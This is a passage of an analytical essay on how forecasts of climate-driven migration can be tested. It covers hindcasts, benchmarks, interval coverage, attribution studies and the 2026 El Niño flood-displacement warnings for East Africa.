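Researchers disagree about when the Syrian drought happened, and the dates affect how close it seems to the war. According to Angermayr and colleagues, some studies place it in 2007–2009 and others in 2006–2011. Selby and colleagues found three different sets of years in the 2015 paper alone. If the drought lasted until 2011, it was still going on when the protests began. But if it ended in 2009, it had been over for almost two years by then, and the winter of 2009–10 had brought average or better rain to the region.

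This problem comes from research practice, and researchers can prevent most of it by choosing their measures before they know the outcome. Missing data and the nature of forecasting do not make it inevitable.

### Why climate models can pass such tests

Projections of global temperature also depend on conditions that may not occur, span decades, and can be tested on only one Earth. Hausfather and colleagues were still able to test 17 of them against temperatures observed up to 2017.

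On a simple comparison, ten of the 17 were consistent with the warming that occurred. But climate modellers can't be expected to foresee economic growth or coal use, so the team also corrected for errors in the assumed forcing, which is the change in the planet's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences, in watts per square metre. They calculated

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

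ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing due to human activity, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming per decade from 0.6 watts of added forcing, and the world warmed by 0.2°C per decade from 0.4 watts. The projected warming was 50% too high, but both ratios give 1.85°C for a doubling, so the error came from the emissions fed into the model, not from its physics.

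After this correction, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. The correction also made some models look worse, which suggests it was not just a convenient excuse like the irrigation in the earlier example. One projection from 1970 matched the temperature record but failed once the team took its forcing into account, so the match was partly luck.

The test works because warming is roughly proportional to forcing when forcing changes slowly, and the ratio stays much the same from decade to decade. Researchers can estimate the forcing without using the model they are testing, and they can measure the warming with thermometers. The closest equivalent for war is the change in conflict per degree of warming. For African civil wars, Burke and colleagues' estimate of that change was positive up to 2002 and negative for the next six years. Researchers have no stable ratio for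 correcting a conflict projection that assumed the wrong amount of warming.

Climate models can also be tested on conditions far outside recent experience, because the physics stays the same. Carbon dioxide, for example, absorbed heat in the last ice age just as it does now. *ClimateBench v2.0* checks models against ancient climates, for which natural records such as sediments provide evidence. Historians can study how droughts affected ancient empires, but those empires had no cash transfers, mobile phones or asylum law, so it is much less clear what their collapse implies for Nigeria in 2060.

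Climate models predicted that the Arctic would warm faster than the rest of the world decades before anyone observed it (*Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2*, 2025), so nobody could have adjusted the models to fit the observations.

Physics has its greatest advantage in forecasting the average temperature of the whole planet, but even those forecasts take years to test. Hausfather and colleagues left a 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years was too short to say much about it, and Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations* treats 15 years as the shortest reasonable period for judging a trend. The models do less well for single regions. NOAA's *Confronting climate models with observations* reports persistent errors in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean, and the models have also failed to capture the recent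 drying of the south-western United States. Farmers respond to the rain on their own fields, which is among the things physical models predict least reliably. Projections of how many farmers will leave are therefore subject to uncertainty about both the rain and how people will respond to it.

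## Which tests are possible now?

Nobody can score a projection for 2050 yet, but researchers can test the model behind it against past years, other models and next year's events. Some of these tests are much harder for a poor model to pass than others.

### Testing on the past

A hindcast from a single starting date is among the easier tests to pass, because the modeller may have picked a lucky year. Schutte and colleagues used a rolling start date for their asylum models, repeating the test from successive years. The OECD guide recommends covering several periods, especially disruptive ones, because a model that does well in calm years may fail when a war starts.

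The guide also describes a stricter form of back-testing, in which the modeller stops adjusting the model and checks whether using it would have led to good decisions. Suppose an agency opens a reception centre whenever the model forecasts more than 50,000 arrivals. Applying that rule to the past ten years would show how often the centre would have opened too late or stood empty. Financial firms often run such tests, but migration researchers seldom do.

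Modellers' knowledge of what happened weakens even a careful hindcast. A team working in 2026 knows about the Syrian war and will tend to choose predictors that would have signalled it. Agencies also revise their data. Today's figure for displacement in June 2019 may include people whom officials registered only in 2020, so a fair hindcast has to use the figures available at the time.

A hindcast is a stronger test when it is compared with a simple benchmark. The OECD guide suggests a constant forecast or a basic extrapolation of past numbers. To compare results between countries of different sizes, it recommends the mean absolute scaled error. This is the model's average error divided by the average error from assuming each year will be the same as the last, with the latter usually calculated over the years used to build the model. If a country's arrivals typically change by 50,000 a year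 and the model's average error is 40,000, the result is 0.8. If another country's arrivals typically change by 2,000 a year and the model's average error is 3,000, the result is 1.5. The model is more useful in the first country, although its error there is about 13 times as large.

The best benchmark for testing whether climate data improve a forecast is the same model without those data. Michelini and colleagues used that comparison for conflict in Africa, but few migration studies have.

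### Do the ranges hold the right share of outcomes?

A model can beat its benchmark and still give forecast ranges that are far too narrow. To check this, researchers count how many outcomes fall inside the model's 50 and 80 per cent ranges. The OECD guide says there is a case for using these ranges instead of 99 per cent ones, because migration data are scarce and extremes are hard to estimate.

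If a modeller's 99 per cent ranges are correct, ten independent outcomes will all fall inside them about 90 per cent of the time. If the ranges hold only 95 per cent of outcomes, this will still happen about 60 per cent of the time. A perfect result is therefore only weak evidence that the ranges are correct.

Ten outcomes are few for testing even 80 per cent ranges. If a forecaster's 80 per cent ranges contain the outcome only 60 per cent of the time, they will still contain eight or more of ten outcomes about one time in six. Detecting that much overconfidence with 80 per cent probability takes roughly 36 independent forecasts. A model that forecasts many countries every month can produce that many quickly, unlike one that makes a single forecast per decade.

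### Giving every model the same inputs

A modeller who runs these checks alone still chooses the countries, the years and the measure of success. In a standardised comparison, an organiser makes those choices and gives every team the same data on climate, population and income. Climate modellers have long compared their models this way.

Schewe and Beyer compared seven projections for Africa and found that they differed by orders of magnitude. Because they had to work with published results, they found it difficult to trace the differences to particular modelling choices. They ask future studies to publish more detailed results so that others can compare them.

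Running the models on common inputs would help to find the source of such a gap. Suppose one model includes only heat and projects 100,000 extra migrants, while another includes heat, floods and rising seas and projects 5 million. The organiser runs the second model with heat alone. If its projection falls to 150,000, the two models give similar results for heat, and most of the gap comes from floods and rising seas. If it falls only to 4 million, most of the gap comes from how the models represent people's response to heat.

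Models can agree and still be wrong, because all of them may leave out the same thing, such as a border closure. Comparing models on past years is more informative, because the organiser can also score each model against recorded migration. Schewe and Beyer recommend scoring each route between two countries separately over time.

### Lodging the forecast first

The strongest test is to publish a forecast before the event and leave it unchanged. Hindsight then can't influence the forecast, and publishing every forecast prevents people from remembering only the successes. The VIEWS challenge tested forecasts of conflict deaths this way and gave its entrants common data.

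Such tests are slow, and they cover only the next few months or years. Passing one doesn't show that a model will work in 2050, in heat that nobody has yet experienced. But if a model can't predict next year's migration better than a simple rule, there is little reason to trust its account of how people respond to climate, unless its makers can explain why the long run should be easier to predict.

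Recording forecasts in advance matters most for experts' scenarios, because it is close to being the only clean test of expert judgement. The OECD guide says that experts' judgements are not usually back-tested, partly because they often concern conditions that have never occurred. It suggests finding a past event that closely resembles the scenario and asking whether the same reasoning would have predicted what followed. That is worth doing, but experts can't exclude what they know about later events in the way a modeller can delete the years after 2010 from a dataset.

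### Measuring what climate change has already done

Schewe and Beyer argue that researchers could estimate climate change's effect on past migration sooner than they could make credible projections. Little such work exists. The IPCC's latest full assessment found that the contribution of long-term climate change to observed migration "has not been quantified so far".

An attribution study runs a migration model twice over the same past years, once with the observed climate and once with an estimate of the climate without human influence. Climate researchers already produce such estimates. The difference between the two runs is the estimated migration due to human-caused climate change. The researchers don't have to guess what incomes or border policies will be in 2050, and they can stay within the years on which they calibrated the model. A simple regression may therefore be adequate, even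 if it would be unreliable for the end of the century.

A model might predict that 1,000 people leave a district every year, plus 20 for each very hot day. If the district had 28 such days last year and would have had 22 without climate change, the model gives 1,560 departures with the observed climate and 1,440 with the counterfactual one. It therefore attributes 120 departures to climate change.

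That calculation changes only last year's weather, but earlier warming may already have made families poorer. If 1,100 people a year would have left the district without any warming, because more people could have paid for the journey, the counterfactual number is 1,540 and climate change added only 20 departures. Schewe and Beyer call the simpler calculation "ahistoric" but consider it useful, as long as researchers say which question they are answering. They also want studies to show that migration from a place changes when *its own* weather changes.

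An attribution study runs a migration model twice, once with the observed climate and once with an estimate of the climate without climate change. Researchers can test only the first run against recorded migration, because nobody has records from a world without climate change. If that run doesn't reproduce the recorded rises and falls, there is little reason to trust the difference between the two runs.

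Schewe and Beyer found only two models that researchers had used to attribute past migration from Africa to climate change. One is by Rikani et al. (2023), with Schewe as a co-author, and the other is by Marchiori, Maystadt and Schumacher (2012).

| | Rikani et al. | Marchiori and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Africa, from a global model | Sub-Saharan Africa |
| Years | 1990–2020 | 1960–2000 |
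| Counterfactual | Pre-industrial temperatures | Climate as in 1960 |
| Effects included | Temperature, through national income | Unusual temperature and rainfall, by any route |
| Moves between countries | 20,000–40,000 fewer | About 5 million more |
| Moves within countries | No estimate | About 170 million more |

The two results have opposite signs but do not strictly contradict each other. Rikani et al. estimated only the effect of warming through slower economic growth, which left fewer people in poor countries able to afford to emigrate. Marchiori and colleagues estimated the total effect of weather through all mechanisms, which could include a small decrease in migration due to lost income and a much larger increase for other reasons. The studies also cover different years and use different counterfactuals.

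But for both to be right, the other effects would have to be very large. Five million people over 40 years is about 125,000 a year, whereas the loss of income in the newer study held back only about 1,000 people a year. The older study's figure for moves within countries is also hard to believe. The towns and cities of sub-Saharan Africa had only around 200 million people in 2000, so 170 million additional moves from the countryside would require a great many people to have moved more than once or gone back.

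Neither model has been shown to explain past changes in migration. Running both for the same countries and years, with the same counterfactual climate, would at least show how much of the difference between their results comes from the models.

### Up to three million people by the end of December

The El Niño of 2026/27 offers a test of a forecast made in advance. On 6 November 2026, UNHCR warned that floods in Somalia, Kenya, South Sudan and Uganda might displace up to 3 million people by the end of the year, according to The Straits Times' *90 million displaced people at risk from climate threats* (2026). UNHCR also gave a lower figure of 770,000, according to the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az's *Эль-Ниньо может вынудить до 3 млн жителей Восточной Африки покинуть свои дома* (2026).

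The numbers probably come from the Danish Refugee Council. DevelopmentAid's *El Niño could displace up to three million people in East Africa* (2026) reports that in August the Council had published scenarios for the same four countries and the same deadline, ranging from 750,000 to 3 million people. UNHCR has its own machine-learning model, but UNHCR (2026) describes it as a tool for displacement caused by slow-onset changes, so it would not suit a flood season.

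In the Migration Policy Institute's *Could a Super El Niño Displace Millions from Their Homes?*, Alexander Kjærum, one of the council's analysts, explains that its forecasters began with the links between past El Niños and displacement in the four countries. Their model combines rainfall forecasts with data on river systems, seasonal patterns, exposure to floods and past displacement. They used it to produce three scenarios of increasing severity. In the worst, Somalia accounts for 60 per cent of the displacement, or about 1.8 million people, and Kenya for 33 per cent, or about 1 million.

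The weather forecast behind these scenarios was fairly confident. *Strengthening El Niño Conditions* (2026), from the regional food security group FSNWG, reports that in August the American weather agency NOAA gave a 95 per cent chance that the El Niño would be strong or very strong by late 2026. Forecasters chose 1997 and 2023 as the most similar past years, according to the WMO's *El Niño impacts Greater Horn of Africa* (2026), and much of the region was wet at the end of both years.

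The displacement scenarios are hard to score because they have no published probabilities. An outcome of either 900,000 or 2.9 million would fit the range. In allAfrica's *Phénomène climatique El Niño* (2026), the council's adviser Pauline Wesolek called 3 million the most serious scenario and the forecast an alarm signal. Headlines that give only the top figure make that scenario look like the forecast.

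A later estimate for Somalia is easier to test. In October, IOM and the Danish Refugee Council projected that 874,319 people could be displaced there between October and December, 92 per cent of them by floods (allAfrica's *UN Agency Warns Nearly 874,000 Could Be Displaced By Floods in Somalia* (2026)). That 92 per cent is about 804,000 people, less than half the Somali figure in the worst August scenario. If Somalia still accounted for 60 per cent of the four-country total, that total would be about 1.3 million. UNHCR still repeated the upper figure of 3 million two weeks later.

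Other warnings about the same rains count different things. OCHA's *El Niño rains could impact up to 3.4 million people* counts everyone in Somalia whom the rains might affect, including people who stay at home. Wanja (2026), in *Kenyans brace for heavy El Niño rains*, reports that Kenya's national disaster centre said 1.5 million people were at risk of being affected. Adding these figures, or comparing them with the number displaced, would repeat the mistake of counting everyone at risk as a refugee.

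The displacement recorded by early December was far below the forecasts, but the figures cover only one month in Somalia and one river delta in Kenya, so they can't be used as a regional total. Xinhua's *Climate shocks, insecurity drive displacement in Somalia* (2026) reports that floods displaced more than 17,500 people there in October, about 2 per cent of the 804,000 projected for the three months. In Kenya's Tana Delta, floods had displaced about 600 households by 26 November (allAfrica's *More Villages At Risk As Kenya Red Cross Warns of Further Flooding* (2026)), or perhaps 3,600 people, assuming six per household.

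Garowe Online's *Floods kill about 270, displacing tens of thousands in Horn of Africa* reports that the regional climate centre ICPAC had counted more than 900,000 people displaced in the region by late November 2023. The Danish Refugee Council puts the final regional total for that year's floods at over 2 million. The two figures may not cover the same countries, but they suggest that much of the displacement can occur, or be recorded, late in the season. The partial figures for 2026 give some reason to doubt the worst scenario, but no reason yet to reject the milder ones.

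Even the final count will depend on definitions. WardheerNews' *Rain and floods take a toll on displaced families around Mogadishu* (2026) reports that storms in early December destroyed homes in settlements for displaced people around the city. If those families move again, a count of movements goes up, but the number of people living in displacement does not.

Aid could also increase recorded displacement, because IDMC's disaster figures include evacuations. The Danish Refugee Council planned to give vulnerable families cash before the floods so that they could move to safety. Wesolek says that 90 per cent of those who received such money in 2023 managed to do so. Relief is unlikely to explain a very low count in Somalia this time, because IOM had raised only 14.4 per cent of the $16.62 million it wanted for flood preparation and response there.

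Once the season is over, the forecasters could rerun their model with the rain that actually fell. If the result is close to the recorded displacement, the original error was mainly in the rainfall forecast. If it is still far off, the model is wrong about how floods displace people. They could also rebuild the model without the 2023 floods in its displacement records, then run it with only the data available in August 2023. Either test could show something about how people respond to floods, but not how much climate change had added to the floods.

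### Turning a warning into a question with an answer

The claim "Severe flooding could displace up to 3 million people in East Africa" is almost impossible to prove wrong, because "could" and "up to" allow any smaller number. The October estimate for Somalia is a better starting point for a test. When IOM published it, a forecaster could have written a question like this one.

| Element | Scorable version |
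|---|---|
| Place | Somalia |
| Event | New displacement with floods recorded as the cause; someone who flees twice counts twice |
| Source | UNHCR's displacement figures for Somalia, as they stand on 31 March 2027 |
| Threshold | At least 800,000 |
| Dates | 1 October to 31 December 2026 |
| Benchmark | The share of past October–December seasons that reached the threshold in the same source |
| Void if | NOAA's final figures show that the El Niño was weaker than "strong" in those months, or UNHCR stops separating floods from other causes |

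The date for reading the source matters because agencies add late reports, and without a fixed date a forecaster could wait indefinitely for a better number. The cause of displacement matters too. Xinhua reports that drought accounted for 70 per cent of the more than 800,000 people newly displaced in Somalia between January and September 2026. Without a rule about causes, a forecast of displacement by floods could look correct because of people who fled drought.

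The void condition makes this a test of what happens in a strong El Niño. By October a strong El Niño looked almost certain, since the International Rescue Committee's *Who will be most affected by El Niño?* described a very strong one as already under way. Writing the condition down in advance still prevents a forecaster from deciding in January that the El Niño was the wrong kind. Low rainfall does not void the question, because predicting rain is part of the forecast. Generous aid does not void it either.

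The forecaster then has to give a probability. IOM did not say whether its figure was a middle estimate or a pessimistic one. If it was a middle estimate, the chance of reaching 800,000 is about 50 per cent. Suppose displacement reached that threshold in one past season in ten, so the benchmark forecast is 10 per cent. If floods do displace 800,000 people, the forecaster's squared error is 0.25 and the benchmark's is 0.81. If they don't, the errors are 0.25 and 0.01. On average, the forecaster does better than the benchmark if the true chance is above 30 per cent.

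A forecast of the number of people displaced would give more information than a yes or no. The 2023 floods displaced 1.2 million people in Somalia, according to the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Hunger crisis threatens Somalia as floods come on top of drought*, so an obvious benchmark is to predict 1.2 million again, the same as in the last El Niño. If the final count is 500,000, the forecast of 804,000 will be wrong by 304,000 and the benchmark by 700,000, but if the count is 1.1 million, the benchmark will be closer.

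Part of this season's outcome is already known, so it is too late to pose the question for this season, but a forecaster could use the same wording with new dates for the rains of spring 2027. IDMC's *Disaster displacement risk in Kenya* (2026) covers the 17 years from 2008 to 2024, which a forecaster could use to calculate a base rate for a Kenyan version. An agency that published an 80 per cent range for each of ten countries before each of two rainy seasons a year would have 40 results after two years. These would provide less evidence than 40 independent results, because a single El Niño can flood several countries at once.
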